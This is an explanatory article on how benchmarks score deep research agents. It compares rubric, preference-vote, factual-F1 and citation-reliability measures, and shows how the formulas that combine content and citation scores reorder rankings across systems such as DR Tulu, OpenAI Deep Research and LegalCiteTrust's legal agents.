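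The reference reports came from Gemini's deep research agent in April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. This could favour Gemini's agent if the judge gives higher scores to writing in the style of Gemini models, or if resembling the reference raises a report's score. Sharma and colleagues avoid reference reports partly because of this kind of circularity.

The RACE score isn't meant to depend on citations. Before the judge scores the reports, a program removes their citation formatting, because long or complicated citations can disturb the scoring. The judge also doesn't open the sources, so a report with invented references could get the same RACE score as one with real references.

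### Asking people which answer they prefer

In pairwise voting, a person asks a question, reads two answers without knowing which systems wrote them, and votes for the better one. The person needs no rubric or reference report. The votes show which answers users like, and that may depend on a confident tone or an attractive layout as well as the content.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study whether people prefer answers with more citations. Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. The 13 models could search the web but mostly wrote short answers, averaging 168 words for simple factual questions and 393 for questions that called for analysis.

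To turn the votes into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength. The larger the difference between two strengths, the more likely the stronger system is to win a vote. They then added features of the answers to the model:

log odds that answer 1 wins = strength of system 1 − strength of system 2 + β × difference in the feature

A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win, after allowing for the systems' strength. The researchers put the differences in each feature on a common scale. The last column below shows the chance that an answer one unit ahead on that scale wins against one from an equally strong system.

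| Feature | β | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations that are irrelevant to their claims | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claims | Not significant | |

The last three rows come from about 800 conversations. For each conversation, a language model matched claims with citations, read the cited pages and labelled whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Irrelevant citations had almost the same association with winning as supporting ones. This suggests that many users saw citations as a sign of quality without opening the links to check them.

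The study doesn't prove that adding an irrelevant citation wins votes. Answers with more citations may also cover more of the subject, and users may have voted for the coverage. The judge also had no label for partial support, and it called some citations irrelevant even though the claims they were attached to differed only slightly from the source. An experiment could settle the question by showing people the same answer with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none.

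In another test, the researchers hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chat setting. Users preferred the version with search in 143 cases and the version without it in 156, with 245 ties. For simple factual questions, however, they preferred the version with search, so at least some of the benefit of searching was visible in the text alone.

### A fluent answer can still be wrong

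An answer can satisfy a rubric point such as "effect on exam marks" with a false statement about exam marks. To catch such errors, an evaluator needs to know what the evidence shows. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz et al., 2026) compares agents' answers with systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organization whose experts gather and weigh the studies on a medical question.

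Their benchmark, SciConBench, turns the stated aims of each review into a question. A model then splits the agent's answer and the review's conclusions into single facts, and an LLM judge compares them:

factual precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

factual recall = share of the facts in the review's conclusions that the answer covers

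Factual F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so an answer scores well only if both are high. Citations don't affect the score, and the judge reads the review but doesn't open the agent's sources.

Suppose a systematic review of school start times reached four conclusions: students sleep longer, fewer arrive late, exam marks don't change, and the evidence on car crashes is very uncertain. The review supports claims A and B of the school passage and contradicts claim C. It doesn't mention the figure in claim D, and claim E is too confident to count as supported. The passage would score as follows:

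- precision: 2/5 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.32
- recall: 2/4 = 0.50
- factual F1: 0.39

The same passage scored 0.75 on the invented rubric. It got credit for mentioning exam marks and road safety, even though it was wrong about one and made too strong a claim about the other.

Jung and colleagues tested eight systems on 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. The agents could search the web, but a filter removed the Cochrane reviews, results with "Cochrane" in the title, and anything published after the review being tested. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best factual F1, at 0.337. Without the filter it scored 0.508, largely because agents could find the review and copy its conclusions.

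GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 on this measure without search tools, almost as high as the best agent with search. Its answers came from memory, with no gathered evidence to support them.

The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 with the filter on. SciConBench's dashboard adds newly published reviews each month and tests recent models from seven laboratories on these reviews and on a fixed set of older questions. This lets readers track progress on reviews that the models can't have been trained on.

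An answer can have a low F1 even if most of it is true. A true statement counts as unsupported if the review doesn't include it, and a short, correct answer may miss many of the review's conclusions. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, they scored 0.95, so the scoring method accounts for little of the gap.

Contradictions are more direct evidence of error. Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. The true rates may be lower, because one mistake by the judge is enough to count an answer as contradicting the review. If each answer contained 20 facts and the judge had a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would find a contradiction in about 46% of answers even if there were none.

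The researchers also tested three services that people already use for health questions, without the filter, so all three could have found the review that answered the question. Google's AI Overview, which appears above search results, had an F1 of 0.384. OpenEvidence, which is designed for doctors, had the highest F1 at 0.522, but about half of its answers contained at least one apparent contradiction.

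Longer answers generally covered more of the reviews' conclusions but had lower precision, so extra length didn't raise F1. In ResearchRubrics, by contrast, longer reports from Gemini's and OpenAI's agents tended to score somewhat higher. A rubric of mostly positive points rewards a report for each subject it covers and often has no penalty for errors its writers didn't anticipate.

Jung and colleagues examined 20 agent logs to find out why answers went wrong. Six logs showed problems with finding or choosing sources, 18 showed problems with combining the evidence, and some showed both. In some cases the agent presented very uncertain evidence as firm, and in others it gave a figure for the size of a treatment's effect that was in none of the sources it had retrieved.

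## Combining the measurements into one score

A benchmark ranks agents by a single headline score. To calculate it, the benchmark's designers have to decide how much weight to give citation accuracy relative to answer quality. Two benchmarks with identical measurements could rank the same agents differently if they combine those measurements with different formulas.

### Averaging citations and content

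ScholarQA-CS2 gives its four measures equal weight:

headline score = (coverage + relevance + citation precision + citation recall) ÷ 4

Two of these measures concern content and two concern citations. The school passage has a coverage of 0.75, a precision of 0.625 and a recall of 0.40, as calculated earlier. Its relevance is 1 because every sentence bears on the question. Its headline score is (0.75 + 1 + 0.625 + 0.40)/4, or 0.69.

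If the agent deleted all five citations, the content would be the same, but both citation measures would fall to 0. The score would be (0.75 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.44. A report without citations can therefore score at most 0.50, however good its content. An agent that cites papers without excerpts can score at most 0.75, because the half credit for titles limits each citation measure to 0.50.

In an average, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. For example, deleting claims C, D and E would leave the passage covering only one of the four points in its rubric, lowering coverage to 0.25, but would raise precision to 0.75 and recall to 1. The headline score would rise from 0.69 to 0.75.

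Some evidence supports averaging. Bragg and colleagues asked experts to rank answers. Where the experts had a clear preference, the average of the four measures agreed with them 68.1% of the time, compared with 38.7% to 63.5% for the individual measures.

### How much of each headline score depends on citations

Few other benchmarks give citations as much weight. *Dr. Bench* (2025), a set of 214 report-writing tasks, multiplies three numbers:

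headline score = quality × focus × source factor

Half of the quality score comes from a general rubric worth 73 points. Nine of those points concern citations, and these nine make up about 6% of the quality score. The source factor ranges from 1 to 1.2 and depends on the share of the web pages experts listed as trustworthy that the report cites, with some credit for other pages on the same sites. If a report cited three of five listed pages, these matches alone would give a factor of 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 3/5, or 1.084.

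A report without citations has a source factor of 1, so it gets neither a bonus nor a penalty. The average factor for the 13 systems tested ranged only from 1.003 to 1.038, and dividing each system's score by its average factor doesn't change the ranking.

| Benchmark | Headline score | Part that depends on citations |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of four measures | 50% |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Geometric mean of seven measures | Two measures of citation support and three of the choice of references |
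| ResearchQA | Share of rubric points satisfied | Varies by question |
| DRACO | Weighted rubric points | 12% of points |
| Dr. Bench | Quality × focus × source factor | About 6% of quality, plus a bonus of up to 20% |
| ResearchRubrics | Weighted rubric points | 3.5% of points |
| DeepResearch Bench | RACE score | None |

The shares for DRACO and ResearchRubrics are based on unweighted counts of points, so citations may have more or less influence after weighting. ResearchQA has about 7.5 points per question, according to Mei and colleagues, so a single point about citations would be worth roughly 13% of a question's total.

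### Reporting the scores separately

DeepResearch Bench reports content (RACE) and citation (FACT) scores separately, so it doesn't have to choose how to weight them against each other. The predecessor of ScholarQA-CS2, introduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), also kept its rubric score separate from its citation score. Readers can then decide how much each score matters.

But other researchers may then report only one of the scores. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which presents a method for training deep research agents, uses DeepResearch Bench but reports only RACE scores. *Super Research* (2026) excludes "citation health", which reflects whether a few sources dominate a report, from its overall score. Its results table ranks Tongyi Deep Research above two OpenAI agents but gives no citation figures for Tongyi.

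A reader who wants a single ranking also has to choose a formula. The table below combines the RACE scores and citation accuracy that Du and colleagues reported for four agents. The last column shows the average of citation accuracy and the RACE score, with RACE converted into a share of the reference report's total score, as in the earlier discussion of RACE.

| Agent | RACE | Citation accuracy | Average | Product ÷ 100 | Average after conversion |
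|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 39.8 | 88.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0 | 62.5 | 36.6 | 83.3 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2 | 66.2 | 38.1 | 81.7 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6 | 61.9 | 33.6 | 75.5 |

Perplexity's agent ranks first by the simple average because it leads Gemini's by 8.8 points on citation accuracy and trails it by only 6.6 points on RACE, the content score. Gemini's agent ranks first by the product, which depends on relative differences, because its RACE score is 16% higher than Perplexity's, while Perplexity's citation accuracy is only 11% higher.

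Conversion moves Perplexity's agent from first to third, although the reports and weights stay the same. The four RACE scores lie within 9 points of each other, while the converted scores spread over 28 points, so the converted scores have much more influence on the average and the ranking even though the weights are equal.

### A geometric mean and one very low score

DeepScholar-Bench, from Patel and colleagues, combines its seven measures with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. One very low measure lowers the score much more than it would in an ordinary average, and a zero makes the score zero.

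OpenAI's deep research agent ranked first of 14 systems with a geometric mean of 0.309 across seven measures, even though only 13.8% of its sentences had full support from the sources cited in or near them. It would rank seventh by an ordinary average of the same measures, with 0.389 against the leader's 0.531.

OpenAI's agent's first place by the geometric mean depends on document importance, which compares the citation counts of the report's sources with those of the sources in a human-written version. OpenAI's agent scored 0.124 on this measure, and no other system scored above 0.026. The system with the best ordinary average scored 0.006, about a twentieth of OpenAI's figure. This difference alone raises the ratio of OpenAI's geometric mean to that system's by a factor of about 1.5. Without document importance, OpenAI's agent is seventh by the geometric mean too.

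### Multiplying by the reliability of the citations

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, use multiplication to score legal research reports in Chinese. Their benchmark has 72 tasks, each with a main question and a list of subtopics, and it measures three things:

- coverage: how fully the report discusses the required points
- evidence richness, which they call support: how many of these points and subtopics the report backs with statutes or cases, and how substantially, whether or not the citations are reliable
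- trust: how reliable the report's citations are

To measure trust, the evaluator scores each citation for existence, fidelity and applicability, usually as 0, 0.5 or 1. A citation fails on existence if the evaluator can't trace the source, as with a "Public Data Management Regulation" that one report cited. It fails on fidelity if the report misdescribes a real source. For example, one report took an argument that a court had rejected and presented it as the court's conclusion. A citation fails on applicability if the source doesn't back the claim. For example, one report claimed that the usual right to revoke a gift doesn't apply to property in a divorce agreement, but the article it cited sets out the general right without that exception.

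The formulas are

trust = average of existence × fidelity × applicability over all citations

final score = (coverage + evidence richness) × trust

The final score ranges from 0 to 2. The three judgments are multiplied, so a citation that completely fails any one of them scores 0.

In the school passage, Adams and Bell would score 1, and Brook and Ellis would score 0. Cole might score 0.5 for both fidelity and applicability, because claim C overstates the study's result. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, so the same overstatement lowers the citation's score twice. Trust would be (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0)/5, or 0.45.

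If the passage cites something for three of the four rubric points, evidence richness is 0.75 and the final score is (0.75 + 0.75) × 0.45, or 0.675.

### What a report without citations should score

Li and colleagues give a report without citations a trust score of 1.0 because they define trust as the reliability of the citations a report includes. They expect the evidence richness measure to reflect missing citations, so the two measures together distinguish agents that cite badly from agents that don't cite.

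But when trust is a multiplier, a value of 1.0 also means that the report loses no points. Without its citations, the school passage would score (0.75 + 0) × 1.0 = 0.75, higher than its original 0.675. Removing the same citations lowers its ScholarQA-CS2 score from 0.69 to 0.44.

Citing sources raises the LegalCiteTrust score only if

trust > coverage ÷ (coverage + evidence richness).

The school passage's trust of 0.45 is below its threshold of 0.50 (0.75/1.50). An agent with few good sources could therefore raise its score by removing all its sources. The incentive is strongest when a report covers its subject well but offers little evidence, because the threshold is then close to 1.

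Giving zero credit to a report without citations, as ScholarQA-CS2 does, removes this incentive. But the report then gets the same credit as one whose citations are all false, even though false citations can do more harm than none. An agent with no source for a claim also has little to lose by adding a doubtful citation if the rest of the report is uncited.

Another option is to leave out the citation measures when there are no citations and average the rest. The uncited school passage would then score (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875, so this option would reward deleting citations even more.

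### Results on the legal reports

Li and colleagues tested seven systems. GPT5, Qwen36 Plus and DeepSeek wrote without search tools, Deli_DR and Qwen_DR were deep research agents, and Deli_LegalAI and Farui were legal products. The last column shows each system's total citations divided by 72 reports.

| System | Coverage | Evidence richness | Trust | Final score | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
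| Deli_DR | 0.920 | 0.300 | 0.806 | 0.982 | 11.4 |
| GPT5 | 0.953 | 0.190 | 0.858 | 0.978 | 2.4 |
| Qwen36 Plus | 0.925 | 0.315 | 0.774 | 0.961 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.937 | 0.260 | 0.808 | 0.959 | 8.5 |
| Deli_LegalAI | 0.873 | 0.274 | 0.804 | 0.922 | 7.9 |
| Qwen_DR | 0.842 | 0.402 | 0.716 | 0.886 | 19.2 |
| Farui | 0.396 | 0.030 | 0.913 | 0.384 | 5.0 |

The order of the top four is uncertain because their final scores differ by 0.023, while the 95% interval for Deli_DR runs from 0.924 to 1.040.

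Farui had the highest trust but the lowest coverage, so a ranking by trust alone would put the least complete reports first. Its trust score of 0.913 may also overstate its citation accuracy. The average existence score across its 360 citations was only 0.657, and a citation's trust score can't exceed its existence score. The overall trust score can be higher than that average because it gives each report equal weight, so a report with one good citation, or no citations, counts as much as a report with twenty bad ones.

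GPT5 scored within 0.004 of first place with only 2.4 citations per report. With no citations and the same coverage, it would have scored about 0.953, less than 3% lower. If no system had cited anything and coverage had stayed the same, GPT5 would have ranked first and Deli_DR fourth. A formula designed to measure citation reliability can therefore produce a ranking that depends mostly on coverage.

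### Whether more evidence means less trust

Qwen_DR cited the most and had the richest evidence, but it had the lowest trust. Li and colleagues tested whether better access to sources would help by giving Qwen36 Plus more search tools for the same tasks.

| Search tools | Evidence richness | Trust | Final score | Court cases cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.774 | 0.961 | 4 |
| Laws | 0.343 | 0.795 | 0.972 | 2 |
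| Laws and cases | 0.486 | 0.743 | 1.033 | 146 |
| Laws, cases and web | 0.420 | 0.744 | 0.990 | 73 |

Law search slightly improved both evidence and trust. Adding case search made the evidence much richer but lowered trust, probably because cases are harder to cite correctly. With both tools, the average existence score was 0.80 for cases and 0.94 for laws. The final score still rose because the gain in evidence outweighed the loss of trust, but on trust alone, law search without case search would have ranked above the two together. Trust fell from 0.774 with neither tool to 0.743 with both, but the 95% intervals overlap, so the fall could be partly chance.

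Across systems, the rank correlation between evidence richness and trust was −0.92, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. This figure comes from only nine points, six from the systems in the first table other than Farui and three from the versions of Qwen36 Plus with search tools. Qwen36 Plus is also one of the six, so it supplies four of the nine points.

The correlation is −0.94 without the three extra versions, so the pattern doesn't depend on them, but six systems is a very small sample. Uncited reports may also contribute to the pattern, since they have no evidence and automatically get full trust.

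Li and colleagues suggest that each added citation is another chance to make a mistake. That would explain why a report with more citations has more errors. But trust is an average over citations, so it falls only if the added citations are worse than the rest. The case citations fit this pattern. An agent may first cite the few laws it knows well and then move on to sources it understands less well.

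In a final experiment, a model revised the reports that Qwen36 Plus had written with law and case search. One version used only the results of the existence check, and the other used the results of all three.

| Reports | Evidence richness | Trust | Final score | Laws and cases cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.486 | 0.743 | 1.033 | 995 |
| Revised after the existence check | 0.449 | 0.813 | 1.097 | 855 |
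| Revised after all three checks | 0.422 | 0.888 | 1.171 | 822 |

The existence check removed most of the untraceable sources, but the remaining cases scored slightly lower for fidelity and applicability than before. Using all three checks improved both scores, and applicability rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

The same three checks guided the revision and scored the result, so some of the gain may come from fitting the reports to the evaluator. The conclusion also depends on the formula. Coverage changed little and the evidence became thinner, so a score that added only these two measures would have ranked the original reports first.

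### Choosing a formula for a purpose

For a literature review tool, an average with about half the weight on citations is reasonable, because researchers follow up the references and may reuse them. ScholarQA-CS2 nearly fits this use, but none of its four measures checks whether the report cites the most important papers. Replacing relevance with reference coverage would fill this gap, but the score would no longer penalize digressions. Designers could also set a minimum for content coverage, so that an agent can't raise its score by deleting everything that is hard to support.

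Many questions people ask a general assistant, such as how to plan a week of meals, need few or no citations. Giving citations half the weight would penalize good answers to these questions, so separate scores for content and citations are more useful. Facts without citations still need checking, which *DREAM* (2026) does by measuring factual correctness separately from citation integrity.

A plain average is a poor choice in law and medicine, because a strong answer to one part of a question can't make up for an invented source in another. Multiplying the scores is stricter, but a report without citations should then get a trust score of 0 instead of 1.0, at least when the question calls for sources. Multiplying two scores for the whole report still doesn't show whether the bad citations belong to minor claims or to the main advice.

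An evaluator could solve this by giving credit for a rubric point only if a source fully supports the claim that satisfies it. The school passage would then score 0.25, because only one of the four rubric points, the one about sleep, meets both conditions. Deleting the citations would reduce the score to 0, and deleting claims C, D and E would leave it at 0.25, so neither would help the agent.

Serious errors would still need separate penalties, such as those in *DRACO*, which deducts up to 150 points for a citation error. Yet only 9% of the points in its medical rubrics concern citations, the smallest share among its ten fields.

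## Comparing the same systems on citation scores and on answer quality

Changing the formula reorders a ranking only when some systems are better at citing than at answering, or the reverse. Shao and colleagues published detailed figures for checking this, comparing their agent, DR Tulu-8B, with about twenty other systems and versions on four benchmarks. Among the strongest systems, citation scores varied far more than content scores. But the systems also differed in citation format, search tools and intended subject, which may explain part of the result.

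### Four benchmarks, one with citation scores

The paper reports how well sources support claims on only one of the four benchmarks, ScholarQA-CS2. This benchmark comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which describes the questions as literature reviews in computer science. ResearchQA and HealthBench score answers with rubrics. The paper reports only the content score, RACE, for DeepResearch Bench.

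These are the results for eight systems:

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench (RACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 87.7 | 75.0 | 36.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 69.8 | 74.3 | 46.3 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 67.3 | 75.3 | 42.3 |
| WebThinker-32B-DPO, report mode | 46.7 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
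| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 66.7 | 40.6 |

Ai2 ScholarQA is a literature review tool that runs on Claude Sonnet. WebThinker and Tongyi DeepResearch are open systems. The paper appeared in 2026, but its cost estimates use prices from November 2025, so the scores probably describe systems available by then. Some of the scores come from the benchmarks' own publications and may be older.

WebThinker and Ai2 ScholarQA nearly tie on ResearchQA but are 41 points apart on ScholarQA-CS2. Ai2 ScholarQA scores about 13 points higher than GPT-5 on ScholarQA-CS2 but almost 15 points lower on DeepResearch Bench.

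Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. The ResearchQA scores of Ai2 ScholarQA, GPT-5 and OpenAI's agent come from samples of 100 questions. When Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on 776 ResearchQA questions, its score on each question changed by 9.8 points on average. These changes partly cancel out over many questions, but the 0.8-point difference between WebThinker and Ai2 ScholarQA is still too small to rank them.

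### What separates the strong systems

The ScholarQA-CS2 score is the average of two content measures and two citation measures. Shao and colleagues also report the four measures separately, and the last two columns of the table below show the average of each pair.

| System | Coverage | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall | Content average | Citation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
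| DR Tulu-8B | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 95.6 | 81.1 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 88.1 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 91.5 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 43.1 | 93.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5 with search | 92.3 | 93.8 | 67.8 | 45.6 | 93.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 83.1 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 29.4 | 90.7 | 49.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 91.6 | 92.7 | 47.3 | 37.6 | 92.2 | 42.5 |
| WebThinker-32B-DPO, report mode | 91.2 | 95.5 | None | None | 93.4 | 0 |
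| Tongyi DeepResearch | 89.5 | 96.4 | None | None | 93.0 | 0 |

Among the six systems that cite, the content averages span 7 points and the citation averages span 44, so citations mostly determine the order of the headline scores. Ranking the six by citation average gives the same order, except that the top two swap places. Ranking them by content average would put Ai2 ScholarQA last instead of second.

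DR Tulu, for example, leads Perplexity's agent by 3.4 points on content and 38.6 on citations. The two content measures and the two citation measures each make up half of the overall score, so content contributes 1.7 points to the gap in that score and citations contribute 19.3.

Bragg and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025. The three best tools in their tests on ScholarQA-CS2 were Asta Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review, which all scored about 85% or higher. Bragg and colleagues attribute the three tools' lead to their citation scores.

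The high content scores may be part of the reason. Most of the coverage and relevance scores are above 90, so even a much better answer could gain only a few points. On harder content questions, the same systems' scores might differ more, and citations would then have less influence on the ranking.

The paper lists a headline score of 79.6 for OpenAI's agent, but the agent's four measures average 76.9. This is likely a copying mistake, because 79.6 has the same digits as 76.9 in a different order and is also the agent's reported average number of citations per answer. The score might instead come from a separate run. The agent ranks third with either figure.

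### Report quality and citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench

In 2025, Du and colleagues also measured both RACE and FACT for 16 systems on the same DeepResearch Bench questions. The systems were the four deep research agents discussed earlier and 12 language models with web search. The table shows five of the language models, with Gemini's agent for comparison.

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
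|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5 | 87.8% | 4.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.1 | 81.8% | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation accuracy of all 16 systems and the lowest RACE score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost as accurate and scored 12 points higher on RACE. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RACE, but its citation accuracy was less than half as high.

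The two Gemini systems are a closer comparison because they share an underlying model, although Google may have trained the agent further. The agent scored almost 14 points higher on RACE and had more than three times as many effective citations, but its citation accuracy was practically the same. Longer research apparently improved the reports without making each citation more reliable.

Across all 16 systems, the correlation between RACE and citation accuracy is about −0.26. It stays close to that value if we leave out the two Perplexity models with unusually low accuracy. With only 16 systems, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance.

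The number of effective citations correlates more strongly with RACE, at 0.67, or 0.53 without Gemini's agent, which cited far more than the others. A thorough report makes more statements and so has more to cite. Whether citation scores and answer quality agree depends on which citation score one uses.

### Results for agents from 2026

Newer agents score higher on RACE. In September 2026, the Meituan LongCat Team compared its agent, LongCat-DeepResearch, with three other companies' deep research products on RACE, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. The team also reported results on ResearchRubrics, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

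| Agent and model | RACE | ResearchRubrics, overall | ResearchRubrics, citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.25 | 79.83 | 65.00 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.95 | 74.21 | 64.43 |
| Claude, Opus 5 | 53.43 | 72.91 | 67.27 |
| Gemini, 3.7 Flash | 50.21 | 64.92 | 32.71 |

The change of RACE judge probably explains little of the improvement over 2025. The benchmark's September 2026 leaderboard also uses GPT-5.5 as the judge, and the four agents from 2025 score only 0.8 to 1.1 points higher there than they did originally. Under this judge, OpenAI's 2025 agent scores 47.84, equivalent to about 92% of the reference report's total, while the newer ChatGPT agent scores 54.95, or about 122%.

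LongCat has the highest overall ResearchRubrics score, by 5.6 points, but Claude scores highest on citation quality. Gemini's agent is last on both, by a much wider margin on citations. The ResearchRubrics judge doesn't open the cited pages, and the LongCat team doesn't report FACT results, so we can't tell from these figures whether the agents' citations became more accurate.

The LongCat team notes that the comparison is also limited because not every system has scores for all the questions, and because Claude's overall ResearchRubrics score comes from outside the study, without results for individual questions to check it against.

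### A negative correlation in 2023

An earlier study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), found a much stronger conflict between citation precision and usefulness. It tested four search engines that wrote short answers with citations, submitting 1,450 questions to each in February and March 2023. Human annotators first rated how helpful and informative each answer was, from 1 to 5, and then checked the citations.

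| Search engine | Perceived usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |

The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying was the cause. If an engine copies a sentence from a page and cites the page, the citation almost always supports the sentence, but the sentence may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but the statements had little relevance to the question.

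To test the explanation, they measured how closely the answers' wording matched the supporting passages using BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. Engines whose wording was closer to their sources had higher precision, with a correlation of 0.80. The explanation fits Bing Chat well but not Perplexity. Perplexity's wording was the least similar to its sources, yet its precision was slightly higher than NeevaAI's.

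Both correlations are based on four engines, and the usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The figures also don't show whether an engine's more useful answers had worse citations. Deep research agents combine many sources into long reports, so copying single sentences may affect their scores less. The 2025 results from DeepResearch Bench show no comparable conflict.

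### Missing citations and citation habits

The citation scores of zero for WebThinker and Tongyi are the weakest evidence that citing accurately and answering well are separate capabilities. According to Shao and colleagues, none of the existing open deep research models output citations, and their developers trained them mainly to find short answers. The zeros show only that the two models' reports lacked citations, so they don't measure how well the models would cite if trained to.

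If Tongyi cited as well as OpenAI's agent, with a citation average of 60.3, its ScholarQA-CS2 score would rise from 46.5 to (93.0 + 60.3)/2, or about 76.6, without any change in its content. That would put it nearly level with OpenAI's agent.

The missing citations also affect the paper's main comparison, in which DR Tulu beats Tongyi by an average of 15.6 points over four benchmarks. The citation average counts for half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score, so DR Tulu's 81.1 adds about 40.5 points to its score there and about 10.1 points to its four-benchmark average. Roughly two thirds of its lead therefore comes from having citations at all. DR Tulu also leads Tongyi on the other three benchmarks, by 4.8 points on DeepResearch Bench, 6.6 on HealthBench and 9.0 on ResearchQA.

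Some of the variation among the systems that do cite may come from how often they cite. Shao and colleagues report the average number of citations and average answer length for five of these systems. The lengths in the table are assumed to be in words.

| System | Citations per answer | Citations per 100 words | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 61.2 | 2.9 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
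| DR Tulu-8B | 35.8 | 1.9 | 71.6 | 90.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 1.2 | 43.1 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5 with search | 28.1 | 1.2 | 45.6 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 8.6 | 0.7 | 29.4 | 68.5 |

Citation recall closely follows citation density. Gemini 3 Pro has a recall of only 29.4 even though more than two thirds of its citations support their claims, so many of its claims probably have no citation. OpenAI's agent gives the most citations, but it spreads them over answers about three times as long as Ai2 ScholarQA's.

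Style alone doesn't explain sparse citation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were prompted to cite all claims from search results and to base every nontrivial claim on retrieved text, yet both left many claims without adequate support. Precision also varies, by more than 20 points in this table, and a system can't improve precision just by citing more often.

### Links, excerpts and paywalled papers

DR Tulu supplies excerpts with its citations, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's agent supply only web links. Under the ordinary ScholarQA-CS2 rules, a citation without an excerpt can earn at most half credit. Shao and colleagues avoided this penalty by automatically fetching the text of each linked page and giving it to the judge as evidence.

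This could help or hurt a system that provides links. A full page may support a claim in a passage the agent wouldn't have chosen as an excerpt, so the judge has more chances to find support. But a publisher's page may show only the abstract. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* also lists dead links, refused requests and CAPTCHAs among the reasons agents fail to fetch pages, and an evaluator's program can run into the same obstacles.

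Suppose a report has 80 citations, and the program can't read 20 of the linked pages. Of the other 60 citations, 50 support their claims. Precision is 50/80, or 62.5%, if the evaluator counts unreadable pages as failures, and 50/60, or 83.3%, if the evaluator leaves them out. The 21-point difference is about as large as the gap in precision between GPT-5 and DR Tulu.

The effect is probably smaller than this on ScholarQA-CS2, because many computer science papers are free to read. It could be larger in medicine, where paywalls are common. To measure it, an evaluator could report the share of pages that the program couldn't read, then obtain the full papers for a sample of those pages and judge the citations again.

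Unreadable pages can't explain all of the difference in recall, because a claim without any citation fails whatever the program can read.

### Subject matter

The reversal between GPT-5 and Ai2 ScholarQA may partly reflect the tasks in DeepResearch Bench, rather than how well each system answers and cites in general. The benchmark covers 22 fields, and half of its tasks are in Chinese. Ai2 ScholarQA searches the scientific literature, which may contain little about consumer products or travel.

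GPT-5's lead depends heavily on the subject, even when only content counts:

| Content measure | GPT-5 with search | Ai2 ScholarQA | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 59.5 | 32.0 | 27.5 |
| DeepResearch Bench (RACE) | 50.7 | 36.1 | 14.6 |
| Coverage on ScholarQA-CS2 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 4.2 |
| ResearchQA | 78.2 | 75.0 | 3.2 |

On the two benchmarks of scholarly questions, the lead is only three or four points. Most of the lead on DeepResearch Bench therefore probably reflects Ai2 ScholarQA's specialization. The benchmarks use different scales, so the leads are only roughly comparable.

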